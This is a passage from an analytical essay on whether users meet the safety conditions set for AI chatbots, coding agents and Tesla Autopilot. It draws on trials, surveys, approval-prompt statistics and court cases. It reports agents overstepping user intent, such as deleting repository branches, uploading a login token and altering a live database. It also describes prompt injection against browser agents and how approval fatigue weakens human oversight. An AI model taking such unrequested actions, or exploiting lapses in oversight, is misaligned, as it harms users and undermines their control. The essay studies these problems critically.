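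An interview of this sort could draw out information that users would otherwise leave out. The study scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, but not what people did after reading it. The basic chatbot ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the study was not much of a test of the latest models.

The evidence on 2026 products is mixed. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the health service that OpenAI launched in January. The researchers wrote 60 cases and collected 960 responses to variations of them. ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but the care it recommended was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies overall. For example, it advised people with a dangerous complication of diabetes to seek care within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, it was also much more likely to change its advice, usually towards less urgent care,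 if a friend or relative in the case had played down the symptoms.

A partial replication, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), argues that the exam-like format of that test contributed to the failures. It compared exam-style prompts with messages like those patients write, using recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although it could not include ChatGPT Health itself. The objection is reasonable, but if wording changes the advice that much, developers' own test scores are also a poor guide to the advice an anxious person will get.

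Unlike the Oxford trial, none of these studies of newer systems followed users through to a decision. They give some reason to think better design can narrow the gap, but they can't show that the gap has closed.

### Warnings, confidence displays and forced pauses

Most chatbots show a short notice such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou and colleagues tested whether a fuller warning would work better. They randomly assigned 500 people to five groups. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. The other four read cards about the risks of language models, and had to wait five seconds on each card before rating its importance and saying whether they already knew the information. The four sets of cards differed in whether they were general or specific to health, and in whether they explained why the errors happen. Everyone then clicked through the same five health conversations with a simulated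 chatbot.

The cards moderately reduced trust in chatbots for health information (by 0.45 standard deviations), and cards about health reduced it further. Overall, people became no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, although those who knew more about AI gained confidence and those who get less enjoyment from thinking things through lost some. People still preferred a chatbot to a web search for emotional companionship, whatever they had read.

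The experiment didn't measure whether anyone checked an answer. It also can't show what the usual one-line notice achieves by itself, because everyone in the comparison group saw a disclaimer. It does suggest that a better warning may make users more suspicious without making them better at telling which answers are wrong.

The difference matters because suspicious users can reject good answers along with bad ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives 90 good answers and 10 bad ones. A suspicious user who rejects 20 of them at random will, on average, avoid 2 bad answers but lose 18 good ones. A user who checks the same 20 and rejects only the bad ones avoids just as many bad answers and keeps all the good ones. Both users rely on the chatbot less than before, but the first rejects more answers, so a study that measured only reliance might count the first as the greater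 success.

Other interventions show the same weakness, according to the earlier research that Zhou and colleagues review. Explaining an AI system's recommendation tends to make people rely on it more without helping them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Showing how confident the system is can bring trust closer to its accuracy and reduce overreliance. "Cognitive forcing", or designing a product to make people stop and think, can do the same, for instance by making them wait or commit to their own answer before they see the system's. Permanent disclaimers, highlighting expressions of doubt and withholding the direct answer have also reduced overreliance in some experiments. The effects vary with the task and the user, and people who know little about AI or misjudge their own ability often benefit less.

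Users can't ignore a forced pause as they can a notice, so a pause comes closer to an enforced condition. However, the product can enforce only the wait, and the user may not spend that time checking the answer.

A lay person can make at least one simple check. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* suggests asking the same question several times, if possible of different models, and comparing the replies. This could have exposed the contradictory advice about the brain bleed in the Oxford trial. It won't help when the models all make the same mistake, and few people are likely to do it for every question.

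### Does checking matter less as models improve?

Developers can fairly reply that people check when checking is easy and somebody has a reason to do it. In court, the opposing side has a strong reason to look up every case, which is partly how the invented cases in *Mata* came to light. Software can now do some of the checking. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, offers a tool that compares all the citations in a document with more than 18 million known ones and flags those it can't find. A law firm that ran every filing through such a tool would enforce one part of the condition. But as Hicks points out, the tool can only confirm that a case exists, and somebody still has to read it.

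A bolder reply is that checking will matter less as models make fewer errors, and the number of court cases offers some support. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 for the fourth by 23 November, although recent decisions may take time to reach the database. He told Robert that the fall was largely due to better models and tools. Lawyers' use of AI seems to have grown over roughly the same period, so cases have probably fallen even further relative to use. Some of the fall could still be due to lawyers checking more after three years of embarrassing headlines.

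A more accurate model can lower the risk even if people stop checking its answers. In the earlier example, an unchecked answer caused harm 100 times in 10,000, and with people checking 30% of answers the typical-use risk was about 72 in 10,000. If the model became ten times as accurate and people grew complacent and stopped checking altogether, the risk would be 10 in 10,000, about a seventh of what it was. Complacency would cancel out the improvement only if it also led people to use the chatbot about seven times as much, or for more dangerous things.

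The argument supports the claim that the model is accurate, but not the original claim that the system is safe because people check. If the remaining errors are subtle, such as a real case that doesn't quite support the point, a check will catch fewer of them. Suppose it catches half, instead of 19 in 20. Even if every user checked, the risk would fall only from 10 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, so the instruction to check would reduce the risk much less than before.

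Risk does not necessarily fall with each new model. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 15,555 real health conversations from four countries in the Global South. The share of high-risk conversations rose with each step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and fell with GPT-5.2 only in India and Nigeria. People may have asked the newer models harder or more personal questions, so the conversations could have become more dangerous even if the models improved. That still counts as a rise in risk if the safety claim is about the product in use. Doctors are scarce in these places, so many users would have found it difficult to follow the usual advice to ask one.

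## Do people supervise AI agents as the instructions assume?

An agent can do harm before anyone reads its answer. Anthropic's internal log of such cases includes Claude deleting branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and trying to alter a live database. Each time, the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended. Approval prompts are meant to let the user stop such actions.

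The safety claim that relies on the prompts therefore depends only on what she does when a harmful command comes up.

### Approval rates in everyday use

Anthropic published figures on how people use the prompts in Claude Code in March and August 2026.

| What Anthropic counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Approval prompts that users accepted (March account) | 93% |
| Approval prompts that users accepted (August account) | 97% |
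| Plans that users rejected when Claude proposed one | 39% |
| Users who had ever bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with the prompts off | 25% |

Shell commands are typed instructions to the computer, and some can wipe a folder or send data elsewhere. According to Anthropic, by June 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that were practically equivalent. These people may supervise their agents in other ways, but they have largely stopped using prompts to do so.

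The approval rate is harder to interpret. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous. A perfectly careful user who refused only those would approve 99.9% of prompts, and a user who never looked would approve 100%. A rate like 97% doesn't show whether users are checking for danger, because most of the refusals probably concern harmless commands that the user didn't want.

Anthropic contrasts the 3% of prompts that users refuse with the 39% of plans they reject. This shows that users will object when they see something they dislike, but a plan gives them far more to dislike. Someone may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, whereas a request to list the files in a folder leaves little room for disagreement.

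The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. A growing share of users had rules that let routine commands through without a prompt, which should have left a riskier mix of prompts and lowered the approval rate. It rose instead, either because users paid less attention or because Claude proposed fewer bad commands. Finding out which requires showing users a command that is known to be dangerous and counting how many refuse it.

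### Why attention fades

Research on older kinds of automation gave good reason to expect few refusals. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) covers industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where engineers had automated most of the work and left a human operator to watch for faults. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments, going back to 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that people cannot reliably watch for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it.

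Her second problem may fit AI agents even better. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. If the computer decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, the operator cannot really verify its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Operators also lose skills they no longer use, so a programmer who mostly supervises agents for a year may get worse at spotting a bad command.

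Unlike a quiet control panel, an approval prompt gets the user's attention by stopping the work until she answers. She will notice the prompt, but she may not notice that it differs from the fifty before it. Psychologists call this habituation, and researchers have also found it with browser security warnings. Similarly, Bainbridge observed that operators who have to keep a written log to stay alert can write down numbers without noticing what they are. How fast attention fades also depends on the task, the person's experience and the feedback they get, so the older research can't provide a figure for Claude Code.

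Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They point out that the user must supervise the agent while pursuing her own goal, using information that arrives faster than she can read it. They argue that developers tell her to review and double-check but give her almost none of the tools she would need. The companies agree at least about fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the coding tool Cursor, likewise accept that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

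### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew it only as a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

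Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped 6 that the check would have let through. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. The check's performance did not change with session length.

The 17% is arguably stronger evidence against the approval prompt than the 5%. Testers who had only just started approved a dangerous command about five times out of six, and fatigue within the session can't explain that. Showing them fewer prompts would probably have helped only a little. They may have brought a habit of clicking approve from their own work, not understood the command, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter. The 13.6% is also not quite a compliance rate, because some testers may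 have met the condition by reading the command and still not seen the danger.

The study's main weakness is its artificial setting. A tester whose own files aren't at risk has less reason to refuse than a programmer whose employer's database is. But people are often more careful when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so part of the fall from 17% to 5% could come from testers who click quickly getting through more prompts. The company was also arguing for a product change, and the result depends on which commands it chose as clearly dangerous.

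These are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as the refusal rate for working programmers. They are a weaker defence of the original claim, which would hold only if the true rate were much higher. Even programmers four times as likely as the testers to refuse would still approve nearly half of such commands.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. A grade of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained an action at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for.

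These figures are consistent with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Both are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use. They also aren't comparable if the monitoring tends to flag the two kinds of session for different reasons. And if users choose manual approval for their riskiest jobs, manual approval will look more dangerous than it is.

### What other studies found

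Programmers' accounts also suggest that close review is inconsistent. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Code review can miss the harm from these actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

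Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to be only that heavy users hear of more problems and approve more carelessly. Another warning about the risks is unlikely to make this group much more careful.

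Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and ran a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, with slightly more encouraging results. Of the 107 people who answered the survey questions on permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee found careful reading exhausting, and another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

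In the same survey, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This selective attention is probably the best defence of the approval prompt, since a user could approve hundreds of routine commands and still stop at the one that mattered. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a command chosen to be clearly dangerous. People may sincerely intend to look harder at risky requests and still miss them in the middle of a job.

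Even attentive users can miss a harmful action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which overlap with those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A short, ordinary-looking command can start a long script that the user never sees. The study only covers cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often review works.

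Clearer prompts might therefore help, and one experiment gives some support. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The prompts described each action in plain language. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked an average of 59.6% of these seven, and still allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

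That is far better than 13.6%, but the test was much easier. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants weren't looking for a rare event, and they had no work of their own to finish. Some decisions counted as failures may also have been reasonable. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while only 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

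In another group, participants could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which suggests they wanted the final say, but they then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

Users can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let about 20% of sessions run without approval prompts, and experienced users let more do so. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring the work. For a long task, monitoring may well be a better use of someone's attention.

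People mostly monitor whether the agent is doing the job properly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People also can't interrupt a command in time if it does its damage in a second.

### What Anthropic changed

In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions, unless the user had already chosen a different default. In October, it announced the same change for most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. OpenAI had already begun offering users of its coding agent Codex an automated reviewer in place of their own approval in April (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

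Anthropic had motives besides safety. It reports that business customers who use the check complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Still, it tested a condition of use, published an embarrassing result, and stopped relying on that condition by default.

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the live systems that a business runs on. This makes sense if an expert reads a handful of commands with full attention, but the survey by Wu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that this happens. The 65 developers in the survey who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Safety-critical systems aren't the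 same as production infrastructure, but the result shows that high stakes don't guarantee careful review.

### Asking the public to spot a manipulated agent

Programmers can often read the commands that an agent shows them, but many buyers of newer agents can't. Claude Cowork, which Anthropic launched in January 2026, works with a person's files and apps, and Claude in Chrome works in the web browser. Both may read emails and web pages written by strangers, which exposes them to prompt injection. At Cowork's launch, Anthropic's help page told users to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection".

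Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, objected the same day. "I do not think it is fair to tell regular non-programmer users" to do this, he wrote in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (Willison, 2026). People who don't know what an agent normally does have no basis for judging whether an action is suspicious, however careful they are. Willison also admitted that he habitually runs Claude Code with the permission prompts off, so even an expert who writes about these risks doesn't always supervise as the instructions assume.

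Willison had been more pessimistic the year before. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), he repeated his expectation that the whole idea of a browser extension that acts for its user was "fatally flawed". Both times he credited Anthropic with being open about the risks.

The developers concede much of this objection. In *AI Browsers*, Nielsen quotes OpenAI's chief information security officer as calling prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" after OpenAI released its own browser. Anthropic tells users that the chance of a successful attack is not zero. Its reply, in effect, is that the user's watchfulness is only one layer of protection and that other layers provide most of the protection.

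Claude in Chrome no longer needs the user to approve every action, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* supports this change with results from tests using attacks supplied by professional security testers. Of the attacks that reached the model, 3.8% succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with no extra safeguards, and none succeeded with the full set. With the safeguards on, 0.3% of attacks still succeeded against another model, Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

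If these results hold up in real use, the request to watch for suspicious actions adds little protection, so it does little harm that most users can't comply. But Anthropic calls prompt injection "a moving target". If an attack gets past the safeguards, only the user is left to stop it, probably after months in which nothing went wrong. Bainbridge warned that operators stop monitoring effectively when an automatic system has worked acceptably for a long time.

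The current help page, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, still contains the line that Willison criticised, but it also tells users not to expect to check every command. Instead, it tells them to look for Claude opening files or websites they never mentioned, or for a task growing beyond what they asked. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* adds sudden changes of topic and unprompted requests for sensitive information. This advice is fairer because a woman who asked for a summary of her emails needs no technical knowledge to see that Claude shouldn't be opening her bank's website. She does need to be watching when it happens, though, and Anthropic warns that Claude could act on a planted instruction before she notices.

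Anthropic also enforces some of the advice in its products. Cowork can't permanently delete files until the user clicks "Allow", and Claude in Chrome asks before it opens a financial site. These questions are rare and easy to understand, so an ordinary user is more likely to answer them well. However, the deletion rule doesn't apply when Claude operates the computer by clicking and typing on the screen.

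Anthropic advises people to switch to manual approval for other risky work, such as tasks that involve sensitive accounts or where mistakes would be hard to undo. A user has to recognise such a task before it starts, and then read the prompts more carefully than Anthropic's testers did. She can't watch scheduled tasks, which can run while her computer is off. Anthropic acknowledges this and asks her to keep such tasks simple and check the results afterwards, but it also holds her responsible for whatever the tasks do.

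## What happened when Tesla relied on drivers to stay attentive?

Tesla asked its customers to supervise an automated system years before Anthropic did, and a federal investigation, a recall and a jury trial have followed. The system, Autopilot, combined cruise control, which managed the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. This is Level 2 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale of driving automation, which means the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and take over when necessary.

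According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the owner's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads and required "a fully attentive driver" who held the wheel and was always ready to act. Each time the driver switched Autosteer on, a message repeated the instruction to hold the wheel.

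Tesla partly enforced driver attention. The car measured the slight turning force, or torque, that hands exert on the wheel, and warned the driver when it detected none. Drivers who didn't respond could lose Autopilot for the rest of the drive, which NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, described as a "strike out". Later, Tesla also used a camera in the cabin. Hands on the wheel are easy to measure, but they are only a rough sign of the attention that safety depended on. Fortune (2022) reported NHTSA's finding that in many crashes the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, and still did nothing to avoid the collision.

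Tesla did not enforce the restriction to certain roads at all. Drivers could activate Autopilot on two-lane country roads that the manual ruled out. In 2017, after a fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. The board investigates accidents but cannot order recalls. Tesla did not respond to the recommendations, according to the Florida court.

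### What the regulator found

NHTSA had closed an early investigation of Autopilot without finding a pattern of defects. It opened another in August 2021, after eleven crashes involving stationary emergency vehicles, and closed it in April 2024. By then it had reviewed 956 crashes, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It excluded 489 of them for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

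For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could work out how long the hazard had been in view (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024).

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

A car at 70 miles an hour covers about 155 metres in five seconds. Yet in 82% of the crashes with data on braking, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, despite having satisfied Tesla's checks on driver engagement.

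The crash figures, like the court cases about invented citations, don't measure how many people met the condition. But NHTSA could show that the checks let inattentive drivers carry on, and that the design made inattention more likely. If a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched itself off, whereas the rival systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that did so much of the driving. It concluded that this mismatch had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

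In another 111 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off Autosteer by accident, usually by moving the wheel, while cruise control stayed on and maintained the car's speed without keeping it in its lane. NHTSA still regarded inattention as a key factor, but some of these drivers may not have known that they had to steer again. Telling them to supervise the system would have done little without a clearer signal of what it was doing.

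### A recall that reached nearly every car

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every car it had built for the US market with Autosteer. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the company accepted that its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances. It also said that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the agency's investigation.

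Tesla's remedy was an over-the-air software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* told owners that the recall did not disable Autosteer. Drivers could still use it on roads it was not meant for.

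By January 2026, 2,007,492 cars had the update, or 98.8% of the total, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a garage visit could match that rate. But the figure doesn't show whether the update fixed the defect, which concerned drivers' behaviour.

NHTSA began to question the remedy on the day it closed the original investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and drivers could easily reverse it. Inattentive drivers are presumably among the least likely to opt in to closer monitoring. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that NHTSA also tested cars with the cabin camera covered and could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. We can't tell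 from 20 crashes among two million cars whether the update reduced the risk, because that count leaves out any crashes it prevented. The camera test is better evidence because it directly examined the mechanism that was supposed to help.

### Was Autopilot safer anyway?

Tesla's best answer is that Autopilot could make driving safer on average even if some people misuse it. The company published crash rates that appeared to show cars on Autopilot to be far safer than cars without it, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed that universal use would have saved about half a million people. Crash rates from ordinary roads are in principle the right kind of evidence, because they include drivers who look at their phones and so measure the risk of typical use.

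According to NHTSA, Tesla's data mostly cover crashes in which an airbag or a similar device went off, but an airbag goes off in only 18% of police-reported crashes. If cars on Autopilot crashed exactly as often as other cars, comparing Tesla's count with a national count of all police-reported crashes would make Autopilot look five or six times as safe. Tesla also missed some severe crashes, for example when the car had no mobile signal or the impact broke its antenna.

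Comparing Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas driven by hand avoids the first problem, since Tesla counted crashes the same way for both, but the driving still differs. Tesla intended Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Drivers may also take over when conditions get difficult, and a crash soon afterwards could then count against manual driving. A fair comparison would need similar drivers on the same roads in the same weather.

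Tesla has a fair complaint about comparisons with other carmakers. Its cars report many crashes automatically, while most rivals depend on customers to report them, so a simple count can make Tesla look worse than it is. NHTSA accepted that comparing crash reports was not enough and also relied on the circumstances of each crash. It therefore established that drivers could have avoided many of these crashes, but not that Autopilot raised the overall risk of driving.

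### Benavides v. Tesla

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, partly to help with his 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo in Florida. On 25 April he was driving with Autopilot engaged on an unlit two-lane road a few miles from home. He was pressing the accelerator, which raised the car's speed to 62 miles an hour, above Autopilot's limit of 45 on that road. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

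The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor warned McGee about them. Its records also showed that he had struck out 23 times in three months of ownership, often less than ten minutes after the last time. He would pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and carry on with Autopilot. He had already struck out once on the day of the crash. Tesla had unusually detailed evidence that he was ignoring a condition of use, but it had not given him any training or significantly restricted his use of the feature.

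In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone, arguing that he had neither read nor followed its warnings, had overridden the cruise control with his foot, and had admitted that he would not have crashed if he had watched the road. The company said that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped in those conditions. More than 70 models had comparable driver assistance, but only one, a Cadillac, restricted it to certain roads, and only four cars watched the driver with a camera. Tesla also warned that almost any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers, and that holding manufacturers liable for this would discourage features that save lives.

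These are serious arguments, but one of Tesla's points can also be used against it. Tesla argued that McGee was in control because the car had detected his hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds, yet for part of that time he was groping for a phone on the floor.

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom had rejected the argument that McGee was indisputably the only cause. An injury can have several legal causes, and the plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to rely on it too much. McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that watching for stop signs was his job, but also that he had expected the car to stop for a parked car. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone in any car. One of them, Mary Cummings, thought the 2023 update would probably have prevented the crash, because McGee would probably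 have been under suspension from Autopilot that day.

On 1 August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). It assigned the other 67% to McGee, who was not a defendant and had already settled with the plaintiffs. Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) reports that Tesla owed $42.6 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The jurors evidently accepted most of what Tesla said about McGee but still thought the company should have designed for drivers like him. Marquette University Law School's faculty blog infers that they agreed with criticism that Autopilot worked on roads it was not meant for and did too little to keep drivers attentive.

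Tesla maintained that McGee was "solely at fault" and that the case "was never about Autopilot" (Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*). In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla appealed to the 11th Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, co-signed by NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, and others. On the same day, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). If the court based that limit only on Tesla's share of the compensatory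 damages, the total would fall to about $170 million.

Juries have also sided with Tesla. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury found that Tesla bore no blame (Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). In 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a driver who crashed into a Texas home and killed a grandmother had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Unlike a driver who sues over his own crash, Benavides and Angulo had never agreed to supervise Autopilot, and a warning on McGee's screen could have protected them only if he acted on it.

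### What a name promises

Tesla's manual told drivers to stay alert, but its publicity often suggested that they didn't need to. Tesla stated in one commercial that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Two days before the Florida crash, Musk predicted that within about a year drivers would make the car less safe by intervening. NHTSA also objected to the name Autopilot because it suggests that the driver is not in control. Other carmakers preferred words such as "assist" and "team".

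A federal judge in California took a similar view in a case about a driver who died in 2023, when his Model S hit a parked fire engine at about 70 miles an hour with Autopilot on. In May 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria found the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a fraudulent misrepresentation claim go ahead, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He dismissed another claim that Tesla had concealed information. Tesla settled in September 2026 on confidential terms, so no jury decided whether the name had misled this driver.

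The name's effect on behaviour is less clear than its critics suggest. In a German survey commissioned by Tesla, 7% of drivers (47 of 675) thought the car could drive itself. Cummings admitted she had no empirical data showing that the name confused users. There is also no evidence that McGee saw the commercial, though he had probably watched videos online, including one of people driving Teslas hands-free.

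The dispute has moved on to Tesla's more capable system, which can also drive on city streets. Tesla sells it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), so the name includes both the claim and, in brackets, its condition. NHTSA counted 75 crashes with an earlier test version separately from the 467 in its Autopilot findings. In June 2026, Tesla settled a case over a pedestrian's death that involved the system. It is also fighting a class action by buyers who accuse it of false promises about self-driving. Tesla argues that there is no proof all of them saw the disputed statement on its website (Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*). That is a reasonable point, but it applies equally to warnings, so a company can't assume that buyers read the conditions on its claims either.

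The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve marketing terms for cars authorised as self-driving. A car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone inside monitoring it or the road in order to step in, so a system that needs supervision does not qualify, however rarely it makes mistakes. A business that markets a car without that authorisation under a reserved term commits an offence. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally not criminally liable for the way it drives.

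This stops a company from using a name that implies a car is safe unconditionally when its safety depends on the driver paying attention. It should help the 7% who think the car drives itself. It would do less for someone like McGee, who testified that he knew it didn't. A car sold as "driver assistance" can still steer well enough that its driver stops watching the road.

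## Do bans and recommended safeguards hold in practice?

Tesla's manual listed the roads that Autosteer was meant for, but the car let drivers use it on others. AI developers set similar limits on who may use a system and what they may do with it, and they tell other companies which safeguards to add before building on it. Meeting these conditions takes less effort than watching an agent or a road for hours. The bans only require people to refrain from something, such as a nine-year-old from using the system or a would-be abuser from misusing it. How well the limits hold depends largely on whether the product can detect a breach.

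### Children below the age limit

ChatGPT and Grok have a minimum age of 13, but many younger children use chatbots. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* reports a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, published in October 2026 by the institute's parent, Common Sense Media. The survey found that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion (a chatbot that plays a friend, partner or fictional character). About a quarter of those aged 9 to 12 used AI at least weekly.

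These figures don't give the share of children who broke a developer's rules. A child may have typed a question into a parent's account with the parent watching, and one try counts the same as daily use. But if the age limit kept many children out, use should jump at 13. Instead, it rises by about nine percentage points a year both from 9 to 11 and from 11 to 13. With only about 135 children for each year of age, the sample could miss a small jump, but probably not a large one.

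Teenagers aged 13 to 17 are supposed to have a parent's permission. In an earlier survey of 1,204 children by Common Sense Media (2026), 86% used AI, and more than four in ten said no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety. Some of those parents may have agreed to the terms without discussing them, which would satisfy the contract but do little to support a safety claim that relies on parents to judge whether their child is ready.

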